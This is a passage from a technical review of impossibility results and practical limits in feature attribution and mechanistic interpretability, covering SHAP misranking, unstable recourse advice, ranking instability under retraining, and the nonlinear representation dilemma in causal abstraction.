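### Local answers and complete totals

Even in simpler settings, additive completeness contradicts local sensitivity, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows. Local sensitivity requires a feature to get zero if the model doesn't respond to it within some fixed distance of the input. For example, if a function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its output is flat on both sides of x = 2, so a local attribution there has to be 0. But the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of x = 0, so a complete attribution has to be 1. Ordinary sensitivity,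 which requires zero only for features the model never responds to, is compatible with both completeness and linearity. According to the same paper, the three become incompatible if a strong symmetry requirement is added.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove a related result for saliency maps, which are attributions to the pixels of an image. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and is linear within each. They want the map to be the same throughout a region because the network responds to changes in the same way throughout it, and they call this requirement weak dependence. This requirement conflicts with additive completeness, because the output varies within a region and the sum of the attributions has to vary with it.

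Their theorem uses a broader notion of completeness, under which it is enough that some formula recovers the output from the map and the input. A linear model with D features has D weights and a constant, which makes D + 1 numbers, while a map has room for only D. (One can hide two numbers in the digits of one, so the argument has to exclude tricks of that kind.)

In one example, Integrated Gradients changes its ranking of two features although the model's behaviour stays the same. The output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions at (1.5, 1.5) are 2.5 and 3.5, so the second feature seems more important. At (4, 4) they are 10 and 6, so the first does. Yet at both points the output is three times as sensitive to the first feature as to the second. The ranking changes because Integrated Gradients adds up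 slopes along the whole path from the baseline. The early part, where the second feature matters more, makes up two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) but only a quarter of the path to (4, 4).

The remedy that Srinivas and Fleuret propose is a richer output. They also give credit to the network's biases, the constants that its units add to their inputs. For a ReLU network with biases b,

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

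where ∇ₓf and ∇_b f are the slopes with respect to the inputs and the biases. These "full-gradients" satisfy both weak dependence and the broader kind of completeness. For the function that rises and then goes flat, written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the input gets 0 at x = 2 and the first constant gets 1. This is exact, but a large network has a great many biases, and it is hard to see what a reviewer would do with the credit given to each. For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret therefore combine the numbers into a single approximate map. It did better than existing methods in two tests that remove pixels from images, one of which also retrains the network, but the compression gives up the exactness. For the effect of a change to the input, the relevant part of the full-gradients is still the plain gradient, with its restriction to small changes.

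Explanations that work by removing features involve a similar trade-off. According to Suzuki and Wang, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2023 that if the set of functions that count as interpretable is fixed in advance, a removal-based explanation such as SHAP cannot be interpretable, consistent and efficient (additively complete) at once.

If "interpretable" means that each feature adds a fixed amount, an interpretable explanation can't always predict both the effect of each feature alone and their total effect. In the earlier example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, the output rises from 0 to 1 only when both features change. An explanation that is right about each feature alone must assign 0 to both, so its total is 0 instead of 1. Shapley values assign ½ to each, which gives the correct total but wrongly predicts that changing one feature alone raises the output by ½.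 Adding a term for the pair solves the problem here, but 20 features have 190 pairs, and some models also need terms for larger groups.

### Shapley values and irrelevant features

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) criticizes SHAP because it can give the most credit to features that make no difference to the prediction. The paper uses a logical definition of relevance, based on sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set.

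One of their examples has three features that can each be 0 or 1. When the first feature is 1, the output is always 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 0, 3, 2 and 3 as the other two take the values (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). At the input (1, 0, 0), the first feature therefore guarantees the output by itself, and the other two are irrelevant. But if all eight inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values of the three features are −1/24, −4/24 and −7/24, so the first feature has the smallest value in magnitude and the third has the largest. An overseer who relied on these values and changed the third feature would not change the output.

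The first feature gets a small SHAP score because its contributions cancel out. The average output is 1.5. If SHAP reveals the first feature before the others, the expected output falls from 1.5 to 1. If SHAP reveals it last, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. The other two features contribute only when SHAP reveals them before the first. Their contributions are never positive, so they add up instead of cancelling.

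The example is tiny and treats class names as quantities, so calling class 3 "class 7" would change the Shapley values but not the classifier. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the same misranking can occur in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to regression models, whose outputs are real quantities, including models whose output can't change abruptly. These results show that misranking is possible in many kinds of model, but not how often it occurs in the models people use. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of such functions to future work.

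A defender of SHAP can also reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that an irrelevant feature should have no importance under any sensible measure, and that the smallest change that alters a prediction never involves an irrelevant feature. This argument is strong if the overseer wants to know what would change the output, but weaker if the overseer wants to know why the output differs from the average, since the second and third features do affect the output one would expect before learning the first. Relevance is also limited because it doesn't measure how much a feature matters, only whether it does. In a network that outputs a precise risk score, almost every input has some effect on the last decimal place, so almost every feature is relevant and the reviewer still can't tell whether debts matter more than income.

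Molnar defends imperfect methods on more general grounds, arguing that a method should be judged by whether it does more good than harm across all its uses, not by a single scenario in which it misleads someone. Molnar thinks measuring this is practically infeasible, and relies partly on experience, in which different methods usually gave a coherent picture of the same model. Sarpong and Commey cite a less encouraging comparison, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Molnar is right that counterexamples don't prove a method is harmful overall, but an overseer deciding whether to approve a particular loan needs more than the method's good record in other cases.

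The critics have since turned to repairing Shapley values. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still call the use of Shapley values in SHAP a prime example of "provable lack of rigor". But *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps the Shapley formula and changes the value given to each set of features, using a logic-based definition meant to remove the known failures. One simple version gives a set the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the three-feature example, the first feature then gets all the credit and the other two get none.

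To compute such a score, someone has to establish which sets of features guarantee the prediction. This means proving a statement about every possible input, usually with automated reasoning software, and it quickly becomes difficult as networks grow. If a lender uses a large network and an applicant is hoping for a raise, it is much easier to change the income and run the model again.

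## Can explanations stay the same when the input shifts slightly or the model is retrained?

Explanations can't always stay the same when the input shifts slightly or the model is retrained and still be both useful and faithful. For some models, advice that works for everyone has to differ sharply between two nearly identical people, which is often tolerable. When two features carry almost the same information, equally accurate models can differ in which one matters more. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn about the data, but much less of one for someone who oversees a single model that won't change.

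An explanation can be stable under small input changes without being stable under model updates, and vice versa. A linear model's gradient, for example, is the same for every input, but retraining the model on slightly different data can change the gradient a lot. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) treats the two kinds of stability as separate requirements.

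Sarpong and Commey distinguish two kinds of stability under small input changes. An attribution is continuous if its change can be made as small as desired by keeping the input change small enough. It is Lipschitz stable, which is stricter, if it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Plain gradients often have neither property. For example, the gradient of a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 with slope 1 and then stays flat drops abruptly from 1 to 0 at x = 1. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input, removes such jumps. For some purposes, though, a correct explanation has to change abruptly.

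### Why useful advice has to jump

Suppose a website accepts a profile photo only if the person stands out from the background. Let x be the background's brightness minus the person's, scaled so that the website accepts the photo when |x| is at least 1. The user can change the background's brightness by at most 1.

If x = −0.1, darkening the background by 0.9 is enough, but lightening it would take 1.1, which is out of reach. If x = 0.1, only lightening works. We can write the advice as a number, negative for "darken" and positive for "lighten". For rejected photos, it has to be negative whenever x is below 0 and positive whenever x is above 0, so continuous advice would have to be zero at x = 0. But the user at x = 0 can succeed by changing the brightness by 1 in either direction, and advice of zero gives neither direction. The advice therefore has to flip abruptly at x = 0.

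Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove a general version of this result. The photo check example is also theirs. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can make a change that would work, it points towards such a change. This requirement is lenient, because any working direction will do, the size of the attribution doesn't matter, and the attribution can be anything for people who have no way to succeed. The theorem covers any goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the change, such as acceptance or a score 10 points lower. Apart from trivial cases, for every such goal there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

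Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this theorem applies to every attribution method and to counterfactual explanations. An overseer who finds counterfactuals by running the model on changed inputs gets advice that works, but for some models that advice will still change abruptly when the input shifts slightly.

Whether there is a conflict depends on how much users can change their input. If they could change the brightness by only 0.8, nobody with x between −0.2 and 0.2 could succeed, so the advice could pass through zero there without failing anyone it could have helped. If they could change it by 1.2, both directions would work for everyone in that range, but continuous advice would still have to be zero somewhere within it. For people who can change only one feature, Fokkema and colleagues identify exactly which models cause the conflict.

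SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are continuous in the examples that Fokkema and colleagues analyse, so they must fail at recourse for some inputs. When the output is x² and the user wants to raise it, SmoothGrad gives 2x, which fails only at x = 0. Integrated Gradients can fail for many more inputs. Suppose the output is e^(−x²), which peaks at x = 0, and a user at x = 2 wants to halve it and can move by 1. Moving right to 3 would reduce the output from 0.018 to 0.0001. But with a baseline of 0, the attribution is 0.018 − 1 = −0.98, which points left, and moving left to 1 would raise the output to 0.37. The attribution points the wrong way for every user more than 1 to the right of the peak.

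Fokkema and colleagues also tried SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on photos. For one of two rejected pictures, every method gave all the pixels the same value. Adjusting the pixels according to those values would leave the contrast unchanged. This example illustrates the problem, but two pictures are too few to show how common it is.

The points where advice jumps are usually rare, in that they take up no volume in the space of inputs. Fokkema and colleagues warn that many people can still be close to one and would get very different advice after a tiny change. They still recommend putting recourse first when recourse is the purpose of the explanation. That seems right, because the best advice flips where two options are about equally good. A user at x = 0.1 who follows the advice for x = −0.1 has to change the brightness by 1.1 instead of 0.9, and the extra 0.2 matters little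 unless the limit on changes is strict. The jump may do more harm to trust, if two nearly identical loan applicants compare letters and find that one was told to pay off debts and the other to earn more.

### Ways to keep the advice stable

One way to avoid this problem is to give several attributions instead of one. Fokkema and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary idea, reporting the set of all directions that work. If users can change the brightness by up to 1.2, the set is "darken" for x below −0.2, "darken or lighten" from −0.2 to 0.2, and "lighten" above 0.2. Options still appear and disappear as the required change crosses the user's limit, but the advice never switches directly to its opposite. An overseer could remove even these jumps by listing both options for every rejected photo, along with the change each requires. Darkening takes a change of 1 + x and lightening takes 1 − x,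 and both vary continuously with x. However, the explanation becomes longer, and a loan applicant with 20 features may have a great many options.

Another remedy is to describe the change more abstractly. For example, "increase the contrast" is correct for every rejected photo, but the user has to work out how to do it.

Restricting the model also works. If the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point between two accepted inputs is also accepted, the nearest accepted input is unique and moves continuously as the input changes, so counterfactuals are both continuous and recourse sensitive. Linear models meet this condition. The photo check doesn't, because it accepts −1 and 1 but rejects 0. Fokkema and colleagues consider this restriction too limiting for most uses, since adding a single squared feature can bring the problem back.

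### Models whose output jumps

Explanations are easier to prove unstable when the model's own output jumps. Suppose a lender's decision tree gives a risk score of 20% to applicants who spend just under 40% of their income on debt, and 30% to otherwise identical applicants just over that line. Additively complete attributions with the same baseline must sum to 10 percentage points more for an applicant just over the line than for one just under it. With five features, at least one attribution must change by 2 points or more, however close the two applicants are.

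Sengupta and colleagues prove that an explanation must jump wherever the model's output jumps if it meets a faithfulness condition. The condition requires the explanations of two nearby inputs to differ by at least some fixed multiple of the difference in the model's outputs. The conclusion nearly restates the condition, but some such condition is necessary because an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable yet gives the overseer no information. Sengupta and colleagues recommend smoothing the model or requiring stability only away from the jumps.

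A neural network's risk score is usually continuous, but it can be very steep. If the score rises by 10 points over a tiny range of incomes, the attributions still have to change by 10 points in total. The decision to approve or refuse does jump at the lender's cut-off score.

Sengupta and colleagues also propose an index of typical stability, equal to 1/(1 + d), where d is the average change in the explanation under small, realistic disturbances such as measurement noise. They report widespread instability in popular methods on data that included brain recordings, electricity demand and images. But an explanation that never changes scores a perfect 1, so an overseer should use the index only alongside a test of faithfulness.

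### Retraining and the Rashomon property

Suppose the lender's data include salary and bonus, which are collinear, meaning they tend to rise and fall together. Scale each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, call them x₁ and x₂, and suppose their correlation is 0.98. The predictions of the models 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ then have a correlation of 0.998, so the data can barely distinguish the models. Yet salary counts twice as much as bonus in the first model and half as much in the second.

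A class of models has the Rashomon property if, for any two features in a collinear group, the first has the larger attribution in one model and the second has the larger attribution in another. The name comes from a Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The property is most interesting when the models are about equally accurate, as they are here.

The Attribution Impossibility, the main theorem of Caraker and colleagues, concerns rankings of features by importance. If a class of models has the Rashomon property, no ranking can be full, stable (the same for every model in the class), and faithful (never reversing any model's own order).

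The proof starts with two features that two models rank in opposite orders. A full and stable ranking must put the same feature ahead of the other for both models, so it reverses one model's order and isn't faithful to that model.

Caraker and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, so that the ranking must put one feature above another whenever the model does. Under that definition, a tie between two such features is also unfaithful, and faithfulness conflicts with stability even if the ranking doesn't have to order every pair of features. Allowing ties resolves the conflict only under the weaker definition.

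The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, and Caraker and colleagues confirmed this with a computer-checked version. It applies to any attribution method, and to attributions for a single applicant as well as averages over many. The result is modest, because a single ranking obviously can't agree with two models that disagree with each other. It is harder to determine when equally good models disagree.

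### What the theorem needs from the data

Equally good models are bound to disagree about how to rank two features that are perfectly symmetric, meaning that swapping them leaves the data distribution unchanged. Swapping the features inside a model produces a second model with the same expected accuracy but with the two attributions exchanged. The two models therefore rank the features in opposite orders, unless the first model treated them identically.

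Real features are rarely symmetric, and correlation alone doesn't make their ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs of features in data on 32,581 loans from the company Lending Club, although a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age mattered about three times as much as length of credit history, so retraining never reversed their order. The claim in the paper's abstract that no ranking can have all three properties "when features are collinear" is too broad, because the features also need to be similarly important.

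SHAP rankings can differ between accurate models even when the features are uncorrelated. Li simulated credit scores from four independent features and computed SHAP values for five kinds of accurate model. Two of the five reversed the order of the two least important features, whose true values were 24 and 25.

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unequally models treat collinear features. These estimates need further assumptions, such as that a feature's attribution is proportional to how often the model uses it. Their main case is gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree uses salary, only the part of bonus that salary doesn't predict remains useful. That part is a share 1 − ρ² of bonus's variance, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. The theory therefore predicts that the model will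 use salary 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as bonus.

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Measured, one split per tree | Measured, trees three levels deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 |

At high correlations the measured ratios are far below the prediction. A correction factor fitted to the data improves the match for trees with one split, but Caraker and colleagues advise treating all these formulas as order-of-magnitude estimates. The impossibility result doesn't depend on the formulas, since a small advantage is enough to rank one feature first.

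### How often retraining changes the order

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

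The paper calls 68% a conservative figure because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. But luck can also push a fairly stable pair over the threshold. By the paper's calculation, a pair whose true rate of disagreement is 5% crosses it 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 20 such pairs would count as unstable nearly 80% of the time if the pairs were independent. A single unstable pair is also enough for a dataset to count as unstable, even if neither feature matters much. The survey therefore doesn't support the paper's opening statement that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of datasets.

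Their closer study of a single dataset, with 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast tumours, is more informative. Two of the measurements, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped 48% of the time. Across 50 gradient-boosted models, 37% of all pairs of measurements were unstable, or 23% when every model used the same training and test data. Across 20 neural networks, 87% of pairs were unstable. SHAP values for neural networks come from random sampling, which adds noise, but repeating the calculation on one network made only 11% of pairs unstable. Retraining therefore caused most of the instability, and it affected neural networks more than trees, at least on this small dataset.

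The evidence for language models is more limited. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times and ranked words by how much attention the model gave them. The order of 14.5% of neighbouring pairs of words differed between the five versions. Attention isn't a SHAP value, and Caraker and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

Their simulation of loan refusals is closest to the reviewer's situation. It used 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, so many of these applicants would have received a different letter if the lender had used another random seed.

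### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up a full ranking of features. In their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), the overseer trains several models with different random seeds, averages each feature's attribution over them, and reports a tie when two averages are too close to distinguish. The deployed model and its predictions stay the same.

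Averaging wouldn't be enough without allowing ties. If two features are equally important, their averages over a finite number of models will almost always differ slightly, and which is larger depends on chance. The proof that DASH produces exact ties assumes that each feature is favoured in exactly the same number of models. In practice, ties have to be declared using a significance test, for instance whenever the average difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error.

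If the features do differ in importance, the number of models needed depends on how the difference compares with the noise. Let Δ be the average difference between two features' attributions, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. An average over M models has a standard deviation of σ/√M, so, assuming a normal distribution, the chance of getting the order wrong is 5% when Δ = 1.645 σ/√M. Solving for M gives

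M = 2.71 σ²/Δ²

If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For perimeter and area in the tumour data, Δ is about 0.15σ, so the formula gives about 120 models.

The experiments broadly agree. In one test on simulated data, averaging over 25 models instead of using one reduced flips between correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%, and in another test it reduced them to below 1%. But the order of two features, perimeter and area, still flipped 30% of the time with 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50 models, but they trained only 50, so every average used the same models and had to give the same order.

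Significance tests are also unstable at their threshold. If a pair's difference is typically right at the threshold, about half of all ensembles will produce a tie and the other half will rank one above the other. This is milder than a reversal, much as the set of photo edits can gain or lose an option without giving the opposite advice.

Training 25 tree models takes minutes, but retraining a large neural network even once may be too expensive. Switching to a version of SHAP that fills in unknown features from similar applicants takes less computation, but Caraker and colleagues prove that it doesn't help when two features have equal effects and symmetric roles. Their experiments give inconsistent results on how unequal the effects must be before the features' ranking is stable. At a correlation of 0.9, the same difference in effects produced a 48% flip rate in one experiment and no flips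 in another.

### Audits for proxy discrimination

A lender that never uses race can still discriminate through a proxy, a feature such as postcode that stands in for race. An auditor might look for this by checking whether postcode gets a larger SHAP value than a legitimate feature such as income. Caraker and colleagues prove that if the two features are collinear and about equally important on average, the check's result on one trained model is close to a coin flip, so audits of two separately trained models would disagree about half the time.

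Two auditors who apply the same method to the same deployed model will still get the same ranking, apart from sampling noise. If that model relies on postcode, this affects the people it refuses, even if another training run would have produced a model that doesn't. Averaging over many models, as Caraker and colleagues recommend, could hide this reliance, because it could show a tie between postcode and income when the deployed model depends mostly on postcode.

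An auditor of a deployed model would do better to change an applicant's postcode and rerun the model, and to compare refusal rates between groups, than to rely on feature rankings. Refusal rates are likely to be more stable than rankings. For example, the models 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ rank their features in opposite orders but would refuse nearly the same applicants.

### Who needs agreement across models?

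An overseer responsible for one fixed model usually doesn't need explanations to agree across retrained models. The model has one set of attributions, and a ranking can faithfully order all of them. Caraker and colleagues accept this and say the conflict arises in retraining, auditing and comparing models.

Researchers who want to learn about the data do need explanations to agree. According to Caraker and colleagues, published studies of the tumour data have ranked measurements whose order flips in 28% to 48% of cases. Such a ranking may correctly describe the researchers' model, but it isn't evidence that perimeter matters more than area for diagnosing cancer.

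Fixing the random seed makes a ranking repeatable but no better as evidence, because the ranking can still depend on which records are in the training data. When Caraker and colleagues turned off random sampling in gradient boosting, every seed produced the same ranking. But when they then trained on different random selections of 80% of the data, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when only the seed varied.

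A regulator who approves a lender's training process, rather than a single model, also needs to know how much explanations vary when the model is retrained. In a simulation with 50 rounds of retraining, each adding some noise to the data, the correlation between the current ranking and the first round's fell to 0.18 by round 31 and was 0.42 at the end.

Applicants who are refused a loan need an explanation of the model used to refuse them if they want to challenge the decision. But advice about what to change has to still work after the model is next retrained, so the lender could first test possible changes on several retrained models and recommend one that would work for most of them.

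## Does looking inside the network avoid these limits?

Looking inside a network gives an overseer evidence that the outputs alone don't, but it doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. An overseer who accepts any mapping between the network's internal numbers and an algorithm's steps can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. Restricting the mapping makes the result more meaningful but requires an assumption about how the network stores information.

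Most of the explanations discussed so far depend only on how the output varies with the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out which algorithm a network uses. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, to the next. If a reviewer could establish that the loan model first computes the share of income spent on debt and then compares it with a limit, the reviewer could predict the model's decisions on unfamiliar applications.

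### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding whether a network implements an algorithm. To add 27 + 64, the school method adds the ones digits to get 11, carries the 1, and adds 2 + 6 + 1 to get 9 tens, so the answer is 91. In 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If we replace the carry in the first sum with this 0, the school method gives 81. If a network adds in the same way, some part of its hidden state should act as the carry, and copying that part from its run on 18 + 11 into its run on 27 + 64 should change its answer to 81 too.

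An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a map links the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions on the two always have matching effects. Researchers usually test this with swaps like the one above. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

The carry might be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, which recodes the hidden state as an equally long list of new numbers without losing any information. They swap some of the new numbers and convert back:

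h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h₁), with the carry's coordinates taken from φ(h₂))

where h₁ is the hidden state for 27 + 64, h₂ is the one for 18 + 11, and h′ is the state the network continues from. A method called distributed alignment search trains φ to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's.

### Why unrestricted maps fit every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, if φ can be any reversible map, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The theorem covers swaps, where the new values come from running the algorithm and the network on other inputs.

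| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | True of text, and of images whose pixels take finitely many values |
| No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer | Almost certain for untrained transformers with exact arithmetic, and apparently close to true in practice |
| In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models |
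| The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order | Likely for reasonable algorithms, given the size of modern networks |
| The network solves the task | Usually true of a network worth explaining |

A simplified case shows why the theorem holds. There are 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, and each produces a different hidden state. We can therefore build the map as a lookup table, which recodes the hidden state for 27 + 64 as "carry 1, problem 1,234". Swapping in the carry from 18 + 11 gives "carry 0, problem 1,234". No real problem has this code, because 27 + 64 always has a carry of 1. We can therefore assign the code to any unused hidden state that makes the network output 81. Doing the same for every other code that matches no real problem gives a map with a perfect score.

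This construction works regardless of how the network adds. It works equally well for an algorithm that first checks whether the first number is prime, then returns the correct sum if the check was right and 0 if it was wrong. The network almost certainly never checks for primes, but this algorithm adds correctly on every ordinary input, and we can choose the map so that swaps also match.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Building it may require complete knowledge of the network and all its inputs, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training finds such maps.

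### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

In the first experiment, a small three-layer network was given four short lists of numbers and had to decide whether the statements "the first list equals the second" and "the third equals the fourth" had the same truth value. It learned to do this with over 99% accuracy. One candidate algorithm makes the two comparisons separately and then checks whether the results agree.

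With linear maps, the match between this algorithm and the network fell substantially in the third layer, so an overseer might have concluded that the separate comparisons are present only in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed the evidence for this conclusion. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

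The second experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and later says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names recur. Of the models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size.

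Untrained models don't solve the task, so they violate the fifth assumption. But that assumption matters mainly when there is no swap. After a swap, a flexible map can put the network in a hidden state that produces the algorithm's answer, provided the inputs can still be determined from the original hidden states.

Some searches failed. In the list task, a third algorithm starts by copying the first list, and accuracy for it stayed around 50% with every kind of map tested. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear maps were too small. In the name task, maps trained on one set of names worked on new sentences with those names but did badly on sentences with different ones.

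### The nonlinear representation dilemma

The experiments lead to what Sutter and colleagues call the nonlinear representation dilemma. If the map between a network's hidden states and an algorithm must be linear, the search for one can fail, so the claim that the network implements the algorithm is testable. But this test assumes that the network stores information linearly, roughly as positions along directions in the space of hidden states. Allowing the map to take any form removes that assumption, but then finding a map is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

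The linear assumption can be wrong. Suppose a loan model stored self-employment in two numbers, with the same sign for self-employed applicants and opposite signs for everyone else. Later layers could use this information, but no straight line separates the two groups, so a search limited to linear maps could miss it. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found nonlinear storage in real networks. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, "it's back to the drawing board" if representations aren't mathematically linear.

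Researchers can look for a compromise by reporting accuracy for maps of increasing complexity. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, eight-layer nonlinear maps were nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only later. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely, which suggests that they detected something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may have partly learned the task themselves.

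Another safeguard is to require that maps work on new kinds of input, which would have exposed the ones that failed on unfamiliar names. This isn't enough by itself, because a powerful map with enough training data could learn the task in general and succeed on new names too. A researcher can check for this by repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search finds an equally successful map there, the original map's success is not evidence of what the network has learned.

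### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that swaps can give false results even with linear maps. In their thought experiment, a language model correctly chooses between "is" and "are", and has an extra neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The rest of the model ignores this neuron.

To see how a map can exploit it, let g be −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". Let s be a number that makes the model write "is" when negative and "are" when positive. Both subjects are singular, so s = −1 for both. The map from (g, s) to (g, s − g) is linear and reversible. It changes "the man" from (−1, −1) to (−1, 0), and "the woman" from (1, −1) to (1, −2). Copying the first number from the woman to the man gives (1, 0), which converts back to g = 1 and s = 1, so the model now writes "are" after "the man". The map created this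 connection between gender and the verb, though the swap seems to show that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

They prove that such a map exists whenever one direction cleanly separates the inputs into groups, another controls the output, and each group's inputs are close enough together along the first direction. They prove a similar result for rotations, the most common kind of linear map, under stricter conditions.

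The same thing happened with carrying. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but rotations don't reliably find a carry in it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then allowed an additional linear transformation of two coordinates, and swaps controlled the tens digit far more reliably. But when they deleted those two coordinates, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. About 45% of two-digit sums involve a carry, so a model that relied on those coordinates should have made many more mistakes. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on them, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The same kind of transformation could also link the carry to changes other than 10, which makes no sense as a way of adding.

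These results are worrying because an interpretability benchmark had proposed the carry as a plausible real feature. An overseer who checked only whether the swaps succeeded would have accepted the carry as real. Deleting the supposed feature is a simple additional test, at least when the model performs the task.

Tighter limits on the map may help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines representations using linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. This limit would exclude the map in the gender example, which lengthens (1, −1) to (1, −2), but not rotations, which preserve length.

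### One network with several explanations

Retraining can change which feature matters most, but this needn't trouble an overseer responsible for one fixed model. Mechanistic explanations can conflict even when the model is fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One network that Méloux and colleagues studied had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for "first only" and "second only". They tested just two candidate algorithms, and the network matched both perfectly under swaps, each in several places. They also found many smaller parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly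 by themselves, and several consistent interpretations of the neurons in each part.

The search covered groups of neurons and didn't involve training a nonlinear map, so restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Nobody can repeat this exhaustive search on a large language model, where the problem could be better or worse.

Whether this matters depends on what the overseer wants to do. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people change it. By that standard, two explanations that do this equally well are equally useful. But an overseer who wants to monitor or delete a particular variable needs to know where it is, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine its location.

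### What the neuron findings change

In autumn 2026, several researchers reported that single neurons in language models are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. Researchers had thought that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which is one reason they trained separate tools to isolate those concepts. If neurons are understandable as they are, an overseer can study them without an alignment map.

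Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job.

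In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of their work for Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

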